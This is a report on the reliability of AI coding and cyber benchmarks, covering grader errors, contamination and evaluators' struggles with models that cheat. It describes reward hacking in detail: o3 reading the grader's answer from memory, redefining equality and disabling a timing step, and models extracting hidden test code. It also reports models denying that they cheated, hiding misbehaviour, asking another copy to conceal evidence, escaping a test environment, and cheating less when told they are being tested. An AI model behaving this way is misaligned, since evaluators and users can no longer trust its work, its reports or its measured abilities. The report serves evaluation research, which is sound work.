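Some models did much better than guessing. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, requires a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

The projects in SWE-bench are public and popular, so the data that developers train models on is contaminated with the projects' later versions, release notes and discussions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes running the benchmark without network access to prevent cheating, but that can't remove what a model learned in training.

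To see how far the problem went, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in Verified. GPT-5 could see the original fix and had 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce it. A separate model judged how much task-specific information the questioned model revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the task for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected pattern for valid usernames in Django when given only the task's ID number.

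The example from Opus 4.5 is weaker evidence. The model quoted four lines of code and a comment from the astronomy library Astropy, but the fix in that task was to delete those lines. They were in the public code before the fix, so the model may have remembered the old library and not the fix. Another limitation is that OpenAI's method shows that a model remembers something, but not how often it uses that memory during an ordinary test, and OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks affected. The `edit_only` case is better evidence on that point, because the model showed its memory while doing the task.

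Contamination distorts scores most on tasks with narrow or wide tests, because a model that has memorized the original fix can supply the unstated details. Suppose two models both solve 90% of the 418 sound tasks. The first has memorized none of the fixes, fails all 82 flawed tasks and scores 75%. The second has memorized the fixes for half of the flawed tasks and scores 83%. The two are equally good programmers, but the second seems better and the first's score is too low. GPT-5.2's 31 unlikely successes added about six points to its score, as much as the whole field had gained in the previous six months.

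OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and advised other developers to use SWE-bench Pro, a similarly designed benchmark with longer tasks. OpenAI had found some contamination in Pro too, but less, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

### What a third of wrong verdicts would mean

SWE-bench Pro was soon challenged too. In May 2026 the startup Datacurve released a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, together with an audit of Pro's grader. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and had ten model configurations attempt each task three times. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. The audit put Pro's false-reject rate at 24% and its false-accept rate at 8.5%, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE.

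One false reject resembles the pylint case. The original contributor had reorganised a small internal function. An agent solved the task correctly by writing the same logic directly where it was needed, but the tests failed because they tried to import the internal function.

It matters a great deal what the two percentages are shares of. VentureBeat's wording suggests that Pro's grader rejected 24% of the correct patches and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones. These would be the rates *r* and *a* in the formula given earlier for CORE-Bench, so a model that really solves a share *p* of the tasks would get

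score = 0.76*p* + 0.085(1 − *p*) = 0.085 + 0.675*p*

A model that really solves 80% of the tasks would then score 62.5%, and one that solves 40% would score 35.5%. The true gap is 40 points, but the scores are only 27 apart. Grading errors in both directions therefore make models look more alike than they are.

But the same article also puts the share of wrong verdicts at about a third of all attempts. If one figure were the error rate for correct patches and the other the rate for incorrect ones, the overall rate would have to be between 8.5% and 24%, depending on how many patches were correct. Adding the two figures gives 32.5%, which makes sense only if both are shares of all attempts.

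On that reading, the grader is much worse. If it passed half of the attempts, subtracting the 8.5% of attempts that it wrongly passed and adding the 24% that it wrongly failed would mean 65.5% were actually correct. The grader would have rejected 24 out of every 65.5 correct patches, or 37%, and accepted 8.5 out of every 34.5 wrong ones, or 25%. At those error rates, a true gap of 40 points would show up as about 15.

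A tester who knows the two rates can turn the formula round to estimate a model's real success rate:

*p* = (score − *a*) / (1 − *r* − *a*)

With *r* = 0.24 and *a* = 0.085, a score of 60% corrects to 76%. The correction also divides the margin of error by 0.675, which makes it about one and a half times as wide, so the tester needs more than twice as many tasks to restore the original precision.

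The formula also assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rate for every model, which can't be true on Pro. The best published score was 80.3%, which the formula corrects to 106%. With a false reject rate of 24%, a perfect model would score only 76%. The strongest models must therefore have had a lower false reject rate than the audit's average, either because they guessed or remembered what the tests checked for, or because the 30 tasks gave a poor estimate.

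Thirty tasks is a rather small sample. A test that requires a particular function will fail every attempt that lacks it, so 30 attempts at one task provide much less information than attempts at 30 different tasks. If each task's grading were either right for all attempts or wrong for all of them, the 24% would have a standard error of about eight points. The judge was a language model, which makes its own mistakes, and Datacurve had an obvious interest in showing that the leading benchmark was worse than its own, DeepSWE. But it published DeepSWE's tasks, the agents' attempts and the harness for anyone to check.

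### OpenAI withdraws its advice

Better evidence about Pro came from OpenAI, which had recommended the benchmark. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, and it retracted its recommendation. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task inside its code, running tests and reading failed attempts, before a researcher made the final decision. This found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, forming a view before they saw the AI's analysis, and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

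OpenAI's figure is a share of tasks, whereas Datacurve counted attempts, so the similarity between "30%" and "a third" is a coincidence. A broken task may still grade many attempts correctly, for instance by rejecting ones that are wrong anyway. OpenAI's figure could also be too low, since nobody checked the 445 unflagged tasks as closely.

Many of the faults were again narrow or wide tests, though they were given new names. Some prompts pointed models towards the wrong behaviour. OpenAI also found tests that checked too little and could pass an incomplete fix. Such tests were the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the AI-assisted review.

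The top score of 80.3% is higher than these numbers would suggest. By the engineers' count, 482 of the tasks were sound and about 69 were too lenient, so a model that passed all of these and no others would score about 75%. The best model passed about 36 more, so it must have passed some tasks whose tests or prompts worked against a correct solution. The AI-assisted count also implies an excess, of about 26 tasks. These figures are rough because the engineers often found several faults in one task. Lucky guesses and memorised fixes could both account for the excess, and in Datacurve's sample some Claude models had copied the fix from the project history left in the test environment.

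Frontier scores on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Faulty tests can't explain most of that rise, since the tests didn't change. But once the best models were near the top, their ranking depended heavily on which unstated details each one happened to match.

### New tasks with purpose-built graders

DeepSWE uses hand-written graders instead of tests taken from existing projects, and they check what the program does rather than how the code is organised. Its 113 tasks span 91 projects and five programming languages. Epoch AI notes that Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, which limits contamination. The reference solutions average 668 added lines, against 120 on SWE-bench Pro, yet the prompts are less than half as long.

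The scores are also more spread out on DeepSWE, where VentureBeat reports a range of about 70 points for models that were within 30 points of one another on Pro. GPT-5.5 led with 70%, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 56% and Claude Opus 4.7 with 54%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 39% on Pro to zero. According to the formula, more accurate grading should widen the gaps, but harder tasks can also widen them, and this comparison can't separate the two effects.

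Pro's instructions also seem to have held models back. They prohibit modifying the tests, and Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 wrote and ran their own tests in only 28% and 18% of their attempts on Pro. On DeepSWE, which gave no instructions either way, they did so more than 80% of the time. Checking one's own work is a large part of programming, so Pro's scores probably understated what both models could do.

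Because DeepSWE is public, an outsider could audit it within days. Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, began with the most basic check, running each reference solution through its own grader to confirm that it passes. Every benchmark needs this check, but it cannot find a narrow test. The original pylint fix passes the pylint tests because it is the one solution sure to contain the function name they require. To find narrow tests, somebody has to write a correct solution that differs from the reference.

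### Would the maintainers merge it?

All of these audits treat a patch as right if it does what the issue requires. An engineer judging whether AI can do the work would set a higher standard, because other people must also be able to read and maintain the code. To measure the difference, METR asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and most had passed the automatic grader. The maintainers did not know which patches came from an AI.

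METR also mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers disagree about style, and standards change over the years, so some rejections of AI patches must also be noise. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, METR counted that as 50%.

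After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 points lower than the automatic grader's, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 35 points. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

Dividing by 0.68 applies the correction formula again, with *r* = 0.32 and *a* = 0. This treats every rejected human patch as a reviewer's mistake and assumes that reviewers never accept a bad patch. If some of the human patches fell short of current standards, the adjustment raises the AI's score too much. The adjustment could also be too small, since a maintainer might have recognised a patch that the project had merged years before and accepted it for that reason.

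The reasons for rejection matter as much as the total. Some patches did not fix the problem or broke other code, so they were false accepts by any standard. Others worked but were badly written, and passing them was a mistake only if the score is supposed to show that the code is ready to merge. GPT-5 had noticeably more patches rejected for poor code quality than the Claude models did, a difference the automatic grader could not detect.

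METR also assumed that the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the automatic grader. That implies Verified had no false rejects, which is hard to reconcile with 82 flawed tasks. However, when METR had maintainers check 31 failed patches for 27 tasks, they found a wrongly rejected patch in only one of the 27.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject a correct patch, whereas METR counted correct patches that the tests had actually rejected, and a weak model's patch for a flawed task is often wrong anyway. METR's sample was also small and not random. Even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. Around 44% of the models' attempts failed the grader. If maintainers would have merged 19% of those, the models' adjusted scores would rise by about 12 points, halving the 24-point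 gap. So the assumption could matter a good deal but is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

METR cautions that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor usually revises a patch after the first review, and that better prompts might have fixed many of the style problems. The maintainers' scores therefore don't establish a limit on what the models could do, but they show that a 60% score on Verified doesn't mean a model could close 60% of a project's issues without help.

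### FrontierCode and its current scores

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built the FrontierCode benchmark to test whether maintainers would merge a model's patch. Open-source maintainers wrote the tasks for their own projects, spending more than 40 hours on each, and also wrote the marking criteria (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Some criteria are blockers, which cover faults that would make the maintainers refuse to merge a change. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch scores the weighted total of the criteria it meets.

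Several parts of the design address the failures of SWE-bench. A language model can adapt the tests to fit a correct patch that uses different names from the reference solution, which would have kept many solutions to pylint-4551 from being wrongly rejected. The agent's own tests must fail on the old code, since a test that passes there has not caught the bug. Before a task is added, its author checks for false accepts by trying to pass with a lazy or incomplete solution, and for false rejects by writing a correct solution that differs from the reference. However, a language model that adapts a test too freely could remove a real failure.

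Lu and colleagues claim that FrontierCode is a large improvement over Pro, but they describe the improvement inconsistently. In one place they say its false positive rate is 81% lower, and in another they say it produces 81% fewer false positives and false negatives.

One of their examples shows how strict the merging standard can be. The task is to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning that a program prints. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old printing command for the rest. The output is identical, but the patch fails a blocker because a later change to `LOG_WARNING` would affect only the first line. This gives a maintainer good reason to send the patch back, even though a test of whether the program works should accept it.

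Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks, draws them from 55% more projects, and includes 43% more blockers. It also puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness. If the prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, the agent should fix both.

That is uncomfortably close to a wide test, since the grader again checks for something the prompt doesn't mention. The difference is that a competent engineer could find a second copy of a bug by reading the code, while someone reading the pylint or SymPy issue had no way to know what the tests required. Whether an engineer could have worked out a requirement from the code is a matter of judgement, and FrontierCode relies on its maintainers to judge it fairly.

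| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

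These eight models scored within 11 points of one another on version 1.1, but their scores span 28 points on version 2.0. The two leaders lost about ten points each, while SWE-2 lost 26 and fell from third to sixth. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in the comparison in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

A patch that clears every blocker can still lose marks for style, so a score of 49.1% doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of the model's patches. Some of the criteria may also reject good work, which makes it unclear exactly how much room for improvement is left. Lu and colleagues charted how often the first version of FrontierCode rejected correct solutions and accepted wrong ones. But Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't check those rates or audit the tasks as they audited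 Verified, Pro and DeepSWE.

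## When a model cheats on its test: GPT-5.6 Sol

A weak grader can pass a faulty bug fix even when the model made an honest attempt. A model can also cheat by attacking the grader or looking up the answer instead of doing the task. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026, the model cheated so often that METR could not reliably measure its abilities.

METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected cheating by Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had run in the same harness.

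METR then used the same runs to calculate Sol's 50% time horizon in three ways. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

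METR normally marks cheats as failures, but it did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

### Three scoring rules and ten invented runs

An invented example shows how each rule goes wrong. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks once each. Five take a person one hour, and the model honestly solves four of them. The other five take a person 16 hours. The model honestly solves one of these, honestly fails one, and successfully cheats on three. Suppose also that it would have solved one of those three without cheating. Its real success rate on the long tasks is then two in five, though the tester can't see this.

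| Treatment of the three cheats | One-hour tasks solved | 16-hour tasks solved | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced by honest attempts | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 8.5 hours |
| Marked as failure | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 hours |
| Discarded | 4 of 5 | 1 of 2 | 16 hours |
| Counted as success | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | no limit |

The last column comes from fitting METR's curve to each row. Marking the cheats as failures gives a horizon of 4 hours, less than half the true value, because the model then gets no credit for the task it could have solved honestly.

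If the cheats count as successes, the model gets credit for two long tasks it could not do. It then appears to do equally well on one-hour and 16-hour tasks, so the fitted curve is flat and never falls to 50%. Sol's 270-hour estimate probably arose in a similar way, since METR's tasks provide almost no evidence at that length and the estimate depends on extending a nearly flat curve.

Discarding the runs in which a model cheated biases the result unless the model cheats at random. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions on hard tasks. If a model cheats mostly where it would otherwise fail, the remaining runs make it look more capable than it is. In the example, discarding the cheating runs raises the success rate on long tasks from 40% to 50%.

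Also, only two of those runs are left. If the one honest success had been a failure, the estimated horizon would drop from 16 hours to about one, and if the one honest failure had been a success, the estimate would again have no limit. Discarding Sol's cheats left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, and it had few long tasks to begin with. Only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The interval therefore runs from 13 hours to 11,400, or more than five years of full-time work.

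METR's normal rule works well for measuring how much usable work a model delivers, since a cheated solution is usually worth nothing. But a safety test is meant to measure what the model could do if it tried. There the rule errs in the more dangerous direction, because a model that cheats on a task it could have solved looks weaker than it is. The cheating may even demonstrate ability, since getting hidden code out of a test environment takes some of the skill that a hacking test measures.

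### What METR concluded without a number

METR still judged that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art, and that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible. It also judged that Sol fell short of the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities. METR based these judgments on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities.

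Other benchmark scores can contain undetected cheating too. In *Sol loves to cheat* (jumploops, 2026), a developer describes reaching 94% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, and then discovering that Sol had started to cheat. Undetected cheating raises a model's scores, so if Sol's were unremarkable even with some cheating in them, they are still decent evidence that it was not far ahead of its rivals. They would be weaker evidence if OpenAI had marked many cheats as failures, because the scores could then be too low.

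The trend makes a sudden leap to 270 hours unlikely, but it is only a starting estimate. It would make a leap look just as unlikely for the first model that really did break the trend. Together, the scores and the trend are enough to support METR's broad claim, because a model would have to be far ahead of the others to automate AI research fully. They are not enough to determine whether Sol was better or worse than Claude Mythos Preview, which METR had put at 16 hours or more.

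Later results fit METR's judgement. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the highest horizon for any public model on harder tasks was 27 hours. If Sol's true horizon had been 270 hours in June, it would have been ten times as long. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and cheating may have affected the November figures too.

METR did this work under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published summary. METR says their review did not change its conclusions. It also tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information.

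### GPT-5.4 and the cheating of 2025

The same problem had come up with GPT-5.4 that spring. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news report by Smith, gives METR's preliminary estimates of its time horizon as 5.7 hours under the standard rules and 13 hours with the cheating allowed. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, so GPT-5.4 was slightly ahead of it with the cheating allowed but at about half its level under the standard rules.

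The two readings for GPT-5.4 differ by a factor of 2.3, compared with about 24 for Sol. METR's policy is to publish a horizon once it has an estimate it can stand behind. It added GPT-5.4 to its public chart on 10 April, so the smaller gap apparently still allowed such an estimate.

Cheating was already common in some of METR's tests a year earlier. Researchers usually call this behaviour reward hacking, and METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes several cases from OpenAI's o3. When asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip, o3 wrote one that searched the grader's memory for the correct answer, which the grader had already computed, and returned that. The program also disabled a step the grader needed for accurate timing, so it seemed almost infinitely fast. In another task, o3 redefined the "equals" operation so that every comparison with the right answer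 came out true.

o3 cheated in only 0.7% of runs on HCAST, one of the main sources of METR's time-horizon tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on the machine learning tasks in RE-Bench, and METR found it in every run of one task. METR suggested that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring program, although those tasks may also have been harder, and they used a different harness.

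### One model, several cheating rates

METR notes in discussing Sol that cheating rates also depend on the wording of prompts and task instructions. But when METR added various instructions to a task for o3, including a plain request not to cheat, they made almost no difference. METR ran each version 20 times, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs.

Stricter wording worked better in *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), which tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under the normal prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so 37.1% of the passes were false. A prompt that listed the prohibited actions and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than they had under the normal prompt. The kind of cheating also changed,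 with fewer searches for published solutions and more probing of the test's own computers.

The choice of tasks can matter as much as the prompt. The security company Gray Swan tests for cheating with 25 scenarios, running each several times in different versions. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of these tests, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the same model cheated about 30% of the time on another benchmark built to tempt models into cheating. Both figures may be right, but a buyer who saw only one would get a very different idea of the model from a buyer who saw only the other.

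Models can also rank differently on cheating from one evaluator to another. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave five models cybersecurity tasks in which they had to find a hidden string of characters. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs and Sol in 60. Sol did not stand out as it did at METR, though a difference of seven runs could easily be chance.

### Finding the cheats

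All three scoring rules count an unnoticed cheat as an honest success. Suppose reviewers in the invented example miss one of the three cheats. If they mark the other two as failures, the horizon comes out at 8.5 hours, which is correct only because the missed cheat happens to make up for the task the model could have solved honestly. If they discard the other two, the model has two successes in three on the long tasks, and its horizon jumps from 16 hours to 256. Discarding is therefore risky unless the testers are very good at detecting cheats.

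The main safeguard is to read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did. METR has over a thousand runs per model, so it uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious ones, and staff pick out others by hand. Several people then check each flagged run before METR decides how to score it.

People have to check a monitor's flags because most of them are false when cheating is rare. If a monitor caught 90% of o3's cheats on HCAST and flagged 5% of the honest runs, about 11% of its flags would be correct. Reviewers can clear the falsely flagged runs, but they may never look at a cheat that the monitor missed.

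In 2025 METR compared two ways of finding suspicious runs in the same set of results from an older Claude model. One looked for unusually high scores, and the other had a language model read the transcripts. Both methods found the same two cheats, the transcript reader alone found two more, and the score search alone found one more. The transcript reader therefore caught two of the three cheats that the score search found. If it caught two thirds of all cheats, its total of four would imply that there were about six, one more than the two methods found together. This is only a rough guess because the numbers are so small, and it is probably too low because both methods are likely to miss the subtlest cheats.

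A transcript also includes the model's own account of its work, which can be false. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most models would not admit to cheating when the UK AI Security Institute asked them. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that reading the models' written reasoning did not reveal every case either, and the institute's staff check runs by hand before it publishes results. On the benchmark built to tempt models, peralice at first thought that the graders were wrongly accusing Claude Fable 5.2 of cheating. The numbers in the model's description of its solutions differed slightly from those in its code, and the difference mattered enough that a reviewer who trusted the description would have cleared the model and blamed the grader.

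Some cases are hard to classify even with a complete record. In one METR task, o3 often wrote code to read the answers to a programming contest from its test environment, which contained none. METR counted this as cheating because the model might have learned the habit in training. In another task, models used operations that the instructions had ruled out. METR could not tell whether they were cheating or had forgotten the instructions, so it left that task out of its count.

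Repairing a task closes the loophole for every later model. The tester can also rerun the model on the repaired task and replace the cheated runs with honest ones, which avoids the biases of all three scoring rules. But testers can only repair the loopholes they know about, and they may also have to rerun older models on the repaired task for a fair comparison.

Repairs also matter because a broken task can provoke cheating. The UK institute had accidentally set up one task so that no model could complete it properly. A model kept trying, and eventually ran code that contacted an internet service outside the institute's systems and set off a security alert, though the institute says this did no damage. A tester who looked only at the score would have recorded an ordinary failure.

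Fixing the scoring rule before the runs start stops testers from choosing the result they prefer. With Sol, choosing a rule afterward would have let them report anything from 11 hours to over 270. METR already had a standard rule and still declined to endorse the resulting number. Testers could also agree in advance to publish no single figure if the strictest and most lenient readings differ by more than, say, a factor of three. Undetected cheating also weakens this safeguard, because it raises the strict reading and makes the gap look smaller than it is.

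### Cheating as a result in its own right

Removing cheats from a score makes it a better measure of ability, but it also removes evidence about how the model behaves. METR reported on both Sol's ability and its behaviour. It noted that the model had "overt undesirable propensities", including cheating and concealing misbehaviour, based partly on incidents that OpenAI had shared.

One fair objection is that, in some cases, a model may treat a test as a puzzle in which any solution is allowed, particularly if the task involves hacking. On some tasks, o3 consistently said that its shortcut was what the user wanted. But when METR asked o3 ten times whether the plan to take the graphics program's answer from the grader matched the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. It also cheated in 14 of 20 runs in which the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had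 real consequences, though METR thought the model could probably tell that the situation was contrived. METR knew of only one human tester who had cheated in a comparable way, even though testers were offered bonuses for good results.

Cheating can also have effects outside a test. In July 2026, according to The Decoder, OpenAI models left their test environment and searched another company's systems for a benchmark's answers.

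Still, a cheating rate on a test shouldn't be taken as the rate in everyday use. Transformer cites OpenAI's estimate, based on its employees' coding tasks, that Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 0.25% of them. This is far below the cheating rates on tests, but it covers only serious misconduct, some of it unrelated to cheating. METR's tasks are hard and have automatic graders, much like the tasks developers train their models on, so they probably bring out more cheating than ordinary work does.

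METR found some reassurance in how openly Sol misbehaved. METR argued that if OpenAI's monitoring caught the cheating, it would probably also catch more worrying tendencies, such as seeking power. This is plausible for tendencies as open as the cheating, but it gives little reason to expect that monitoring would catch ones that a model hides. In one incident that OpenAI reported, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

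For the same reason, METR would not automatically welcome a model that cheated much less, since it might only have learned to avoid detection. By December, some rates were very low. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of Gray Swan's tests, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A low rate may well mean that training has improved the model, but for a model like Fable 5.2, it could also partly reflect the model's recognition that it is being tested. On one task, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when given one extra line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected its predecessor, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

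## Cyber tests: longer attack chains and larger budgets

Since 2023, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked how well models can hack, and it caught GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its cybersecurity tasks. Models have become too capable for its tests several times, and agents now work on the newest tests for many hours. What the results mean depends largely on how much computing power each attempt may use and whether anyone is defending the network.

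### From short puzzles to whole networks

Many of AISI's tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model exploits a weakness in a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. AISI reports that in 2023 models could do cyber tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience. No model completed an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at that level, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

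Each challenge tests one skill, but a real attack requires dozens of linked steps across many machines. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes one called The Last Ones, which imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts without any passwords and has to reach a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that it would take a person 20 hours.

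AISI counts complete solutions and gives partial credit by reporting the average number of steps completed. Without partial credit, every model before Mythos Preview would have scored zero. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished, while Mythos Preview averaged 22.

| Model | Range | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex, Claude Opus 4.5 (all 2025) | The Last Ones | 0 of 5 each at full budget |
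| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10, then 3 of 10 in a later report |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished runs |
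| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The gap between three and six successes in ten could easily be chance, but the later version of Mythos Preview also solved Cooling Tower, a second range that the earlier version had not solved. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that some people thought the model was no better than GPT-5.5 because they had seen results for an earlier version, and others because they had compared the two models on nearly saturated benchmarks.

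AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents its hardest range so far, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months on the range with the security firm SpecterOps and expected it to last much longer than it did. The range was too hard for Sol and too easy for both Astra models, so success rates can't separate those two, but speed and cost can. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and $429.

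### Why a chain is harder than its steps

Small chances of error compound over many steps, as they do in long lists of Tower of Hanoi moves. An agent that succeeds at each independent step 95% of the time completes all 32 steps only 19% of the time. Small differences in skill at single tasks can therefore become large differences over a whole attack. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested Sol and GPT-6 Astra on sets of individual tasks. Sol scored 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting software flaws, while Astra scored 100% on both. On Zero Energy, a different test, the two models scored at opposite ends of the scale.

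Completing an attack chain also takes more than the ability to do each step. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* notes that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes.

Real agents' success rates differ from 19% because agents can notice a failed step and try again. If an agent gets one independent retry at each step, its chance of completing a step rises from 95% to 99.75%, and its chance of completing all 32 rises to 92%. But a retry helps only if the first failure was bad luck. An agent that has misunderstood the network will probably fail the same way twice.

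The results for the earlier version of Mythos Preview suggest a mixture of the two. If every step had been equally hard and the agent had stopped at its first failure, finishing three attempts in ten would imply a 96.3% chance of success per step. The failed attempts would then have averaged about 12 steps, but they averaged nearly 18. The agent probably recovered from most ordinary mistakes and got stuck at a few difficult steps later, though ten attempts are too few to be sure.

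Later steps in an attack chain depend on earlier ones, so a model that gets stuck early may not show whether it could do the rest. AISI designed Cooling Tower to test attacks on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of the network, and AISI rightly did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking the industrial part. Starting some attempts later in the chain would have tested that ability directly.

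Partial credit can mislead because it counts every step equally, although some take an expert minutes and others hours, and because an attacker who completes 16 of 32 steps may gain nothing. The rate of complete solutions can also mislead, since an attacker may not need a reliable agent. If a model finishes an attack 30% of the time and each attempt is independent, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* therefore suggests picking a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and reporting the difficulty level at which the model's success rate falls to that threshold.

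### Runs that stopped too early

An agent uses tokens for every command it writes and every result it reads, so a long attack chain can use up the tester's budget before the agent finishes. The tester then records a failure, although the agent might have succeeded with a larger budget. A token limit similarly made Apple's largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles impossible to pass.

AISI limits each attempt at its shorter tasks to 2.5 million tokens. Six of these tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Within the limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth every time (AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). Anyone who saw only the first result would have thought the model couldn't reliably solve the sixth task, when it only needed more tokens.

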